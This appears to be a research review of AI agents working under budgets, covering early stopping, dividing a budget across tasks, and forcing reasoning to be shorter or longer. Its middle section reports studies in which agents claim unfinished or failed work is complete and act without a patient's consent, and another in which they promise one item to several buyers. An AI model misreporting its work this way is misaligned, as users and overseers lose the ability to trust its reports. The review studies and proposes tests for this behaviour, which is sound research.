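Agents don't seem to weigh the remaining gains in this way. *Long-Horizon Scaling* found that they tend to stop right after submitting an attempt, even one that did not raise the score, and that the current score did not predict whether they would stop. For the same average working time, a rule that stopped runs based on an estimate of how much improvement was still possible did better than single runs, taking the best of several runs, or restarting whenever the agent quit.

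In the same study, the two models that stopped earliest ranked last on results per hour allowed, but first and second on results per hour worked. Someone who pays by the hour worked might prefer those two models, while someone with a fixed deadline and a machine already paid for would get more from a model that keeps working.

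## Do agents report unfinished work as finished?

An agent that stops early can still leave useful work if its last message lists what remains, because the user can finish the job or start another run. If the agent reports that the task is complete, the user has no reason to check for unfinished work.

### Early finishes and false reports in patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on patient advocacy, meaning the calls, forms and permissions needed to get a patient the care a clinician has recommended. Its 47 simulated cases were built from real ones, and each model attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs in total. In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair, and the agent has to find out who pays for a new one, get a prescription, arrange delivery, give her safety advice for the meantime and schedule a follow-up.

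Each run had a cap of 150 actions, and the prompt showed how many remained. At the cap, the harness blocked further work on the case but still accepted one final report, so an agent could report that it had run out of actions.

Most incomplete runs ended before reaching the action cap. Of the 1,053 runs that missed at least one required outcome, 744 ended because the agent called the "finish" tool with required work still open, and 219 used all their actions. Vasudevan and colleagues do not explain the other 90, though each run also had a limit of 300 model responses. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had changed something in the case, so agents usually started the work and stopped partway. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the cap, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

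Two reviewers, who did not know the model, the case or the result, then labeled each final report. They found 717 reports that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these (32%) came from incomplete runs. Another 34% of the reports mentioned both finished and open work, and the researchers did not count those as claims. The two reviewers agreed only modestly (kappa 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and other reviewers settled the disagreements. The 32% therefore depends partly on how reviewers distinguish a clear claim from a hedged one.

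Claude Opus 5's claims to have finished were true most often, at 88%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's least often, at 30%. Users need this percentage to decide whether to trust a report, but it depends heavily on how often the model finishes. Opus completed 82% of its runs and Haiku 13%.

The figures also don't show which model is more likely to misreport a failure, because they give only an upper limit for each. Haiku completed 19 runs. If it claimed completion in all 19, and 30% of its completion claims were accurate, it made about 44 false claims, or 36% of its 122 incomplete runs. The same calculation for Opus gives at most 16 false claims, but it had only 26 incomplete runs, so its upper limit is 60%.

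### How common false reports are elsewhere

Vasudevan and colleagues cite higher rates from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which compares agents' claims with the final state of the system they worked in. One of its datasets contains 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani classified the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or offers to transfer the customer as honest failures.

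By this measure, 36% of the failures were false successes and 44% were honest. The remaining 21% matched both kinds of phrase or neither. A human check of 200 messages agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and was between 30% and 35% for the two Claude models.

False successes made up 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures, but only 3% of telecom failures. A possible explanation is that the customer in the telecom simulation can also check and change the state of the system, which makes a false claim easier to catch. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only the telecom setting gave the customer this access.

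The second set came from AppWorld, where coding agents do everyday tasks in simulated shopping, payment and music apps. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each agent could record its verdict on the run as "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret its wording. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a verdict. Advani left out runs that stopped without a verdict and two agent designs that never recorded "fail". In the two remaining designs, 1,042 runs had no verdict. If all of those runs failed, agents recorded a false "success" in 49% of failures.

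*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports similar behavior from much newer models on long coding projects. Each of the 69 projects has 5 to 15 steps, and every step has a time limit of two to four hours, with a timer the agent can see. Claude Opus 5.5 read 2,157 final reports from nine models without knowing which steps had passed. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcomings.

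Steps that an agent called complete failed 57% of the time, only slightly less often than steps overall (65%). The two Claude models tested, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps. No other model did so in more than 37%.

In *CURA* (2026), an agent solved 290 of 361 tasks on a desktop computer and falsely claimed to have completed 64 of the other 71. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that write code to control a robot arm, with 75 attempts for each setup. False success claims accounted for 15.0% of the failures with Astra, and 34.2% and 26.8% with Opus in two different harnesses.

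The table puts these results on a common basis, as the share of unfinished or failed attempts that ended with a claim of success.

| Source | Work | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Patient advocacy | About 22% |
| Advani | Customer service | 36% |
| Advani | Everyday apps, older models | 49–76% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Long coding projects | 52% |
| *CURA* | Desktop computer tasks | 90% |
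| *CodeActionBench* | Robot control | 15–34% |

The differences reflect the scoring methods as well as the agents' behavior. Vasudevan and colleagues excluded reports that mixed finished and unfinished work, while *CURA* counted a partly completed task as a failure. Even so, false reports were common in every setting except the telecom simulation.

### Whether a nearing limit causes them

Many agents make false reports with plenty of budget left. In *Multi-step SWE*, 52% of failed steps ended in a false report, but only 12% ran to within five minutes of the time limit. Even if all of that 12% ended in false reports, more than three quarters of the false reports would still come from agents that stopped earlier. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed. Agents gave the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of failed steps.

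The other studies also contain many false reports that a limit can't easily explain. The *CURA* agent rarely needed its full allowance, and the last 50 steps added only 3.3 percentage points to the share of tasks it solved. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, fewer than the 37 made by agents that admitted failure. BABA-Bench offers indirect evidence on cutting corners. In runs that achieved every outcome but acted without a necessary permission, such as the patient's consent, the median first breach came 42% of the way through.

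This evidence shows that an agent can make a false report without a limit, but an approaching limit could still make one more likely. Comparing runs that ended near a limit with runs that ended early would not show whether it does, because hard tasks take longer and an agent may misreport them for reasons unrelated to the limit.

A hard cap can also lower the number of false reports by ending some attempts before the agent reports anything. The robot agents in *CodeActionBench* give their verdict by calling a tool, so an attempt that runs out of budget before that call ends without a verdict. Tightening the cap could therefore make the agents look more honest. BABA-Bench avoids this problem by accepting a report after the last action.

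*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added deadline pressure to a simulated secondhand market in which agents buy and sell goods for their users. The study tested five models. In each of three separate markets, each model took over the same 20 of the 100 traders for seven simulated days, once with ordinary instructions and once with deadlines. With deadlines, deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and attempts to promise the same item to more than one buyer rose from 71 to 107. All five models made more of these attempts.

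However, the deadlines came with targets. The agents had to make at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, and they also had a payment deadline and a price limit. An agent told to make three sales has a reason to accept more offers even without a deadline. A control group with the same targets but no deadlines would have shown how much the deadlines contributed.

Much of the increase may also follow from the larger number of deals. There were 4.9 attempts at double promising for every 100 deals under ordinary instructions and 5.6 under deadlines. (The comparison is rough, because the deals include purchases and only a seller can promise an item twice.)

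Double promising also differs from reporting unfinished work as finished. In this market, the closest behavior to the latter is confirming a deal before the goods arrive or the buyer inspects them. The five models attempted this 188 times under ordinary instructions, so it can happen without a deadline.

### The experiment that is missing

Nabi and colleagues' placebo test isolated the effect of a budget more cleanly, but they did not check whether the agent described its work truthfully. No published experiment seems to have varied only the remaining budget and counted false reports, so we don't yet know whether approaching a limit causes them.

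Such an experiment would have to separate two effects:

P(false report) = P(unfinished) × P(claim of completion, given unfinished).

A tighter cap increases the share of tasks left unfinished because agents have less time for the work. Suppose agents leave 40% of tasks unfinished and misreport a quarter of those, so that 10% of all runs end in a false report. If a tighter cap leaves 80% unfinished and agents still misreport a quarter, false reports double to 20% of runs. Only a change in the share of unfinished tasks that agents misreport would show that the limit affects reporting.

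Researchers could measure that factor by adapting a controlled test of rushing, in which copies of an agent see different remaining budgets. They would start the copies at the same point, with specific requirements still open, and immediately ask each one for a final report. Any consistent difference in the claims would then come from the number of remaining actions shown, such as 5, 50 or 140. The report should not count against the budget, so that every copy can give one.

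False reports could rise because agents stop sooner or because they describe the same work differently. Letting a second set of copies choose whether to continue would show how much each contributes to any rise.

### Lies, mistakes and omissions

Suppose an agent has to fix three bugs and has fixed two. If it reports that all three are fixed but knows that the third remains, it is lying. If it makes the same report because its own test passed and it believes the third bug is gone, it is mistaken. If it accurately describes the two repairs and leaves out the third bug, every sentence is true, but the user may still conclude that the job is done.

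Counts of false reports include both lies and mistakes. BABA-Bench never showed the agents its list of required outcomes, so an agent could finish everything it knew about and still miss something. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a route known to work, the share of runs in which it reached every outcome rose from 38% to 97%. This suggests many agents stopped because they hadn't found the remaining steps, and those that reported completion may have believed it. But the task description names many of the requirements, as in the walker case, so ignorance can't explain every false report.

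The log of a run helps because it shows what the agent had seen. In one *Multi-step SWE* project, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages, and the program passed every test the agent had. Only two of those tests covered a feature called floats, and the 22 hidden tests of that feature exposed an error. This looks like a mistake. In another project, the same model's own checking tool flagged 11 problems, which the agent judged acceptable. The agent had seen the evidence, but it may have convinced itself that the problems didn't matter.

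The log can also show that an agent's claim is false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 67.9% of runs, the agent did not look at every file it was supposed to review, even when viewing a single line counted as viewing the whole file. If an agent calls such a review complete, the evidence against its claim is in its own history, although in a long run the agent may have lost track of that evidence.

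*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from developers' sessions on real projects and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. These claims include wrong details about finished work as well as false claims of completion. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

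One of those agents merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the change the user wanted updated was still the old version. The agent discovered this only when it checked again after the user objected. Its later admission shows that it could have found the error, but not that it knew of it when it wrote the report.

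A better test of what an agent knows is to copy it just before the final report and ask the copy to list each requirement as done, open or uncertain. The copy should answer without tools, so that it can't discover anything new. If the copy lists the third bug as open while the original reports it fixed, that is strong evidence of a lie. If both say it is fixed, a mistake is more likely. A reviewer could detect omissions by checking whether the report mentions every item the copy lists as open.

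An agent's written reasoning can provide more evidence, but it may omit some of what influenced the report. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in the customer-service tests, it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking the result. This resembles wishful thinking more than a plan to deceive the customer.

Anthropic reports that when a system prompt tells a model to state something it knows to be false, Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models do. The model is following an instruction in those cases, so the finding doesn't show how it reports on its work when its budget is low.

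Training may also encourage false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that a grader who can't check all the work may prefer a report that claims full coverage to one that admits gaps. The study did not test this, but it notes that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. If this is right, an agent could learn to report unfinished work as finished whether or not its budget is running out.

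*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside the model, which it calls "late-stage pressure", that biases agents toward submitting too early as they near their final answer. Changing this activity changed the agents' behavior, and stating the task's constraints more clearly reduced the problem. However, an agent can be close to submitting with most of its budget left. Measuring the same pattern in copies of an agent that see different remaining budgets would show whether the limit contributes to it.

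## What gets dropped when tasks share one budget?

When several tasks share one budget, whatever an agent uses on one task is unavailable for the others. A coding agent with three bugs to fix and ten tool calls might use all ten on one bug and leave two easy ones untouched. The number of bugs it fixes therefore depends on how it divides the calls as well as on how well it codes.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving models six problems at once under a shared budget and comparing the score with what the same model had achieved on each problem alone.

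### How R³-Bench works

The problems cover Olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. For each domain, the researchers built 50 "contests" of three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. They judged difficulty by how much three reference models wrote when solving each problem, and did not show the ratings to the models under test.

In the tool-free setting, the model writes its solutions in one reply, and the budget is a cap on output tokens. In the agentic setting, it works at a command line with a budget of actions. Running or testing code uses one action, while reading files and recording answers uses none. The model sees how many actions it has used and how many remain. When none remain, the harness blocks further computation but still accepts answers. The model gets no official verdict on its answers during the run.

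The researchers measured how many tokens each model used on a contest without a budget, then allowed it 20% of that amount (strong pressure) or 80% (moderate pressure). For six puzzles under strong pressure, this gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 15,500 tokens and GPT-5.5 36 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's budget covered only its reasoning, and a second, uncharged call wrote out its answers. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning turned off, and its answers had to fit within its 36 tokens.

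### The oracle and the equal split

To measure how a model does on a single problem, Wang and colleagues ran each problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels, from 5% to 80% of what the model used on a whole contest. The shares of correct answers at the five levels form the problem's response curve.

The "oracle" uses these curves to find the best division of a contest's budget. It assigns each problem one of the five levels or nothing. This is a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most value into a limited space:

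maximize Σ q_p(ℓ_p), subject to Σ b(ℓ_p) ≤ B,

where q_p(ℓ) is the success rate on problem p at level ℓ, b(ℓ) is the cost of that level and B is the contest's budget. Six problems with six options each give 46,656 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Suppose an agent has eight actions for three problems, and these are its success rates on each one alone:

| Actions | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C |
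|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The best plan is to spend two actions on A and four on B and to abandon C, for an expected 1.6 correct answers. If the agent instead spends most of its actions on C and averages 0.8 correct answers, then

GapRatio = (Oracle − Contest) / Oracle = (1.6 − 0.8) / 1.6 = 50%.

The researchers also calculated a score for an equal split, counting a problem as solved if any recorded run solved it within an equal share of the budget. In the example, each problem's share is two actions. A counts as solved, and so does B, because one of its five two-action runs succeeded. The equal split therefore scores 2, more than the oracle's 1.6. This is a best case, because one lucky run is enough for a full point, and a developer who divided the budget equally could not expect to match it.

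### Results by model and setting

The oracle beat the contest score in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, domain, setting and budget. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools under strong pressure, where both scored 4.46 out of 6. The table gives the average number of correct answers across the three domains, first in the contest and then for the oracle.

| Model | Tool-free, 20% | Tool-free, 80% | Agentic, 20% | Agentic, 80% |
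|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.99 / 3.69 | 3.30 / 4.78 | 3.81 / 5.08 | 4.23 / 5.36 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 / 3.57 | 3.86 / 5.00 | 4.01 / 4.35 | 4.83 / 5.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 / 2.82 | 2.05 / 3.33 | 3.43 / 4.33 | 4.09 / 5.07 |
| Hy-3 | 1.72 / 2.92 | 3.28 / 4.24 | 1.34 / 3.17 | 1.25 / 4.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 / 1.50 | 2.23 / 2.89 | 2.45 / 3.96 | 4.64 / 5.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.07 / 3.10 | 3.13 / 4.20 | 3.49 / 3.97 | 4.83 / 5.15 |

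The gap also varied between domains. Without tools and under strong pressure, Opus fell 12% short of the oracle in mathematics and 68% short in programming. Tools lowered the GapRatio in 27 of 36 comparisons, and the larger budget lowered it in 23 of 36.

A larger budget sometimes lowered the contest score itself. Hy-3 solved an average of 1.22 puzzles with two actions and 0.80 with eight. GLM-5.2 solved 4.48 mathematics problems with three actions and 4.16 with 13. These declines don't depend on the oracle calculation.

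Under moderate pressure without tools, the equal split beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four (DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Opus) according to its results section. Lenient scoring probably explains part of the equal split's advantage. At this pressure, an equal share covers all ten runs at the two levels that use the least budget. If each run has a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds and the problem counts as solved, while a contest attempt with the same chance earns 0.2 points on average.

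### Which problems the models lost

Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random. Under strong pressure, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, when an equal share would be 16.7%. The models therefore seem to have worked largely in list order, and the cap often cut them off before they reached the end. *REST* (2025), which puts several questions in one prompt, similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 often reasoned about the first question and never got to the others.

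Ten annotators read the runs and assigned a main cause to each problem that the oracle would have given budget to but the model missed. The table shows the most common cause in the agentic setting.

| Model | Strong pressure | Moderate pressure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Answer incomplete or in the wrong format (27%) | Stopped after partial progress (67%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started too late (40%) | Started too late (43%) |
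| GLM-5.2 | Budget spent on other problems (42%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| Hy-3 | Budget spent on other problems (95%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Budget spent on other problems (66%) | Stopped after partial progress (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Budget spent on other problems (59%) | Four causes, 25% each |

In one programming contest, DeepSeek-V4-Chat used all ten of its actions on a single problem: five to write and rewrite the program, three to fix file and compilation errors, one to get the program to compile and one to test it. The answer was still wrong, and the agent scored zero. It never opened the other five problems, although it had solved four of them in separate runs with two actions each. The problem that used up the budget was rated easy, so avoiding hard problems would not have helped. After each failed repair, the agent needed to reconsider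 whether another problem was a better use of its next action.

Under moderate pressure, agents more often started a problem and then left it without submitting an answer. When given the same problem by itself, they had solved it in few enough actions to fit the contest's budget, so a shortage of actions doesn't fully explain why they stopped. Agents on longer projects similarly stop with hours left.

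The annotators read 18,000 runs, 1,800 each, without knowing which model had produced them. They had to support each positive label about behavior with an exact quotation. Only one person labeled each run, so there is no measure of how often two annotators would agree. The annotators also saw which problems the oracle had selected, which could have influenced the causes they chose.

The annotators found that four of the models changed strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of agentic runs, while Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did. A stricter label required the change to take account of a factor such as cost, feedback or the remaining budget. Across both settings, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro met it in more than half of its runs. These rates may be too low for models that change course without explaining why, because the annotators needed written evidence. An agent with only two actions also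 has little chance to learn something and adjust.

### How much of the gap an agent could close

A prompt with six problems is longer than a prompt with one, and the extra length could lower scores even if the agent divides its budget well. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Scores were on average 1.1 percentage points lower than when the models saw that problem alone, and the largest drop was 8.3 points, for Qwen on agentic programming. Prompt length therefore explains little of the gap, at least when the budget is generous.

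A bigger problem is that the oracle starts with the model's success rate on each problem at each spending level. An agent has to estimate these rates, and agents are poor at forecasting how much of the budget even a single task will use.

The oracle also benefits from chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at either of the two lowest levels. The oracle can pick whichever level had the better result over five runs, and that better result averages 62%. With six such problems and enough budget for either level, luck alone would add about 0.7 correct answers to the oracle's score. Most problems are less uncertain than this, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the average gap without tools was only 1.16. Even an agent that divided its budget perfectly would usually score below this oracle, so the oracle's lead in 71 of 72 cases is weaker evidence of poor allocation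 than it seems. Using some of the runs to choose the levels and the others to score them would remove this bias.

The published oracle scores don't fully match the method either. Without tools and under strong pressure, the level that uses the least budget still takes a quarter of the contest's total, so the oracle should be able to cover at most four problems. Yet three of its average scores in this setting are above four, the highest being 4.30 for Opus on mathematics. The researchers must have calculated at least some of the budget use differently from how they describe.

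The agentic results under strong pressure are also limited because the budget counted actions but not reasoning. For mathematics and puzzles, it was only one to three actions. Opus could run code only once and still solved an average of 4.46 of the six mathematics problems, so it must have solved most of them by reasoning in its messages. These contests therefore put little pressure on reasoning, the resource the agents relied on most.

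### Simple rules for dividing the budget

A rule that works without hindsight gives better evidence of what agents could recover. Wang and colleagues tried two such rules in the agentic setting under strong pressure. The first, the coverage rule, makes the agent take one action on every problem before it takes a second on any. The second adds that, once every problem has had an action, the agent may use only one more to test an answer it hasn't changed.

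| Model and domain | Actions | No rule | Coverage | Coverage and check limit | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, puzzles | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
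| GLM-5.2, puzzles | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| Hy-3, programming | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Hy-3, puzzles | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

At least one rule beat the agent's own choices in six of the nine cases, but neither did so in every case. Wang and colleagues suggest that the coverage rule helps when a first attempt is informative, as when a program fails its tests, and that the check limit helps more in some domains than in others.

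The action budgets don't support the second part of that explanation. With two or three actions, an agent can't cover six problems, so the check limit never took effect in mathematics or puzzles. Scores with and without the limit still differ by up to 0.40, which must come from the extra text in the prompt or from chance. Many of the smaller differences in the table could have the same causes.

The programming results are more convincing, because seven or eight actions are enough to cover all six problems. The coverage rule improved all three models' results and closed 28% to 65% of the gap to the oracle. In one contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used six of its seven actions on two problems and solved two of the six overall. With the coverage rule and the check limit, it gave every problem at least one action and solved four.

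Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, also found that attempting many problems can be a good strategy. In their USACOArena, agents work on 12 programming problems and spend one budget of credits on tokens, hints and tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried many problems and won 70% of its contests against GPT-5-Codex, which mostly attempted problems it was likely to solve. Codex's best score was higher, at 29 points to Gemini's 19. Halving the budget cut Gemini's average score from 13.2 to 8.3, but doubling it did not raise the score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that ability limits the agents more than budget does. However, they did not measure what each agent could solve on its own, so the agents may also have spent the extra credits badly.

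Under a very tight budget, it can be better to abandon some tasks from the start. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR, a program that decides which questions to attempt. A small predictor estimates how many tokens each question needs before the model has any chance of solving it. CLEAR then sets a price λ per token and gives tokens to a question only if its expected value φ(t) at the best budget t is greater than λt. It adjusts λ until the chosen questions use exactly the tokens available.

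Wan and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With an average of 256 tokens per question, an equal split answered 3.0% correctly, CLEAR 14.6%, and an oracle given the true solution lengths 19.0%. Most of the gain came from skipping questions with long predicted solutions, since keeping only those with the shortest predicted solutions scored 14.2%. At 2,048 tokens per question, CLEAR's lead over the equal split shrank to 1.2 percentage points. CLEAR's task is easier than an agent's, because its predictor was trained on similar questions and each question needs only one reply.

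Real workloads also arrive over time. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 20 computing tasks, released during the first hour of a four-hour run, with limited memory and processing power. All five systems tested scored 13 to 23 percentage points lower than when they did the same tasks separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on one task at a time, and would have needed about ten hours to finish them all that way. It never started 48% of them, while Claude Opus 5 started every task.

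A simple rule of working on two tasks at a time again did almost as well as letting the agent manage its own work. Under this rule, GLM-5.3 scored 1.6 points lower than when it chose for itself on 20-task workloads, and 2.7 points higher on 10-task workloads. More detailed advice led it to start more of the 20 tasks but complete them less successfully, which lowered its score from 44.4% to 39.2%. The number of tasks an agent starts is therefore a poor measure of how well it avoids dropping tasks.

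### Parts dropped within one task

An agent can also neglect parts of a single task. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents on 200 tasks with several requirements each, such as researching ten surgeons, entering them in a spreadsheet and summarizing where they work. With a cap of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements on average but completed 44.5% of the tasks in full. It hit the cap on 39% of tasks. In six of the 12 runs where it scored zero, it kept gathering information and never produced the document.

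Tasks with many parallel parts were especially difficult. For example, when planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, Opus and GPT-5.4 often got stuck collecting schedules and never reached flights or hotels. Both scored zero on every task of this kind. As with the six-problem contests, the early parts used up the budget for the later ones. But dividing the steps equally among the parts would not be enough, because the agent can't book hotels before it knows the dates.

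Agents can favor an easier step within reach over one that has to come first. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household on tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a side table. When the agent was already at the table with the cold mug, one model gave a 63.8% probability to putting it down and only 14.6% to actions toward heating it. When the researchers removed the side table from the goal, the probability of actions toward heating the mug rose to 77.6%. All six models shifted in the same direction, so they could identify the necessary step. The remaining budget was the same in both versions.

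Only some agents drop less of their work when given a larger budget. When Jang and colleagues doubled the cap to 200 steps, Opus completed many more tasks, but Qwen3.5 did not.

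## What happens when reasoning is cut short or prolonged by force?

A reasoning model normally ends its own reasoning by generating a special token, then writes its answer. In budget forcing, the software that controls the model's output inserts this token early to cut the reasoning short or suppresses it to prolong the reasoning. Researchers have tested this mostly on single questions without tools, where the worst outcome is a wrong or hasty answer.

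### Budget forcing, token by token

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced the method as two simple interventions. To shorten the reasoning:

1. The software counts the tokens the model has written since it began to reason.
2. If the count reaches the limit, the software appends the end-of-thinking token and, if wanted, the words "Final Answer:".
3. The model continues from there and writes its best answer so far.

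To lengthen the reasoning:

1. The model tries to write the end-of-thinking token.
2. The software suppresses that token and, if wanted, appends "Wait".
3. The model continues from "Wait", often by checking its work. The software can repeat this each time the model tries to stop.

Both interventions work because the model predicts each token from the text before it, whoever wrote it. In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and tries to stop. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

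The researchers first had to teach a model to reason at length. They selected 1,000 well-formed, difficult and varied questions from a set of 59,029 and collected a Gemini model's reasoning for each. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Only about 54% of the example solutions were correct, but the aim was to teach the process of reasoning.

On AIME24, the 2024 edition of a mathematics competition, the trained model scored 50% on its own and 57% with budget forcing. The set has only 30 problems, so the score rose from 15 correct answers to 17. The gain flattened out by the sixth time the token was suppressed, and suppressing it too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

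After two suppressions, the model scored 53.3% with "Wait" and 50% with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word, a difference of one problem. When the researchers compared training sets on the same competition, a one-problem difference had a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +20 percentage points. The evidence for adding a word is stronger on the larger MATH500 set, where two suppressions without one lowered the score from 93.0% to 90.2%, while two with "Wait" left it unchanged.

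### Whether longer thinking helps

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended reasoning much further. They used three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output. In their first procedure, the software appended "Wait" a set number of times and let the model reason with no length limit after each. In the second, it kept appending "Wait" until the reasoning reached an exact length, between 256 and 16,384 tokens, and then ended it.

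Under the first procedure, accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning grew longer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the smallest model normally reasoned for 385 tokens and scored 82.2%. Its score rose to 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Under the second procedure, accuracy declined as the required length grew.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is an illusion. In their account, longer reasoning makes the model's answers more varied, and some of the extra variety happens to land on the right answer. They illustrate this with a model whose answers are spread along a line in a bell curve, and a reward that is also a bell curve, centered somewhere else. The expected reward is

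E[r] = exp(−d² / 2s) / √(2πs),

where d is the distance between the two centers and s is the sum of the two variances. This is highest when s = d². Suppose the centers are 3 apart and the reward has a variance of 1. As the variance of the answers rises from 0.25 to 8, the expected reward rises from 0.01 to 0.08. At a variance of 100, it has fallen back to 0.04. The model's typical answer has not improved at any point.

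The researchers also measured how much the smallest model's answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. This fits their account, but confused or repetitive reasoning would also produce varied answers, so the measurement doesn't show that variety caused the change in accuracy.

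The bell curve is also a poor model of a mathematics problem, because it places answers on a line where those close to the best one earn partial reward. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, and there are many wrong ones, so random variation would rarely produce the right one. A five-point rise therefore probably includes some real corrections, like the recount of "raspberry". Whatever the cause, a user who asks one question is more likely to get a correct answer.

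The measurements in the two papers are compatible. Muennighoff and colleagues stopped extending the reasoning at an average of about 7,300 tokens on competition problems, by which point accuracy had levelled off. Ghosal and colleagues made a model use about 41 times its normal length on school arithmetic, where there is much less for extra reasoning to find. A short extension can let the model catch a mistake, but after many extensions it is mostly rereading its own text.

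The papers also seem to disagree about whether to use a token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two at 16,000 tokens in total. A majority vote over independent attempts raised the smallest model's GSM8K score by 10 points, while repeatedly adding "Wait" to a single attempt lowered it by 12. Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting could not match long reasoning, but their votes came from the original Qwen model, before they had trained it to reason. Their comparison therefore reflects the effect of that training as well as how the tokens were used.

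Later tests give little reason to extend reasoning by default. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) repeatedly told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to wait and keep thinking. The model improved modestly in mathematics but did worse on FrontierScience, a set of science questions. After the first few rounds, it rarely changed its answer, and with more rounds it often repeated itself.

Adding a single "wait" to a model's reasoning usually made its translations worse. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) inserted the word when eight models tried to stop reasoning. This often added 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning, and 55 of 64 quality scores fell. But medium-sized Qwen3 models improved finished drafts when they were allowed 500 or 1,000 tokens of reasoning to revise them. Further reasoning seems to help more when the model has a complete draft to examine.

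Liu and colleagues told search agents to "Wait" because the agents had tool calls left. These agents were in a better position, since another search could bring in new evidence.

### Learning a better word than "Wait"

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, trained a replacement for "Wait", an ordinary word that happened to work. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary, which started with the same internal representation as "Wait". They then used reinforcement learning to adjust only that representation, rewarding correct answers in the expected format. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software inserted the new token.

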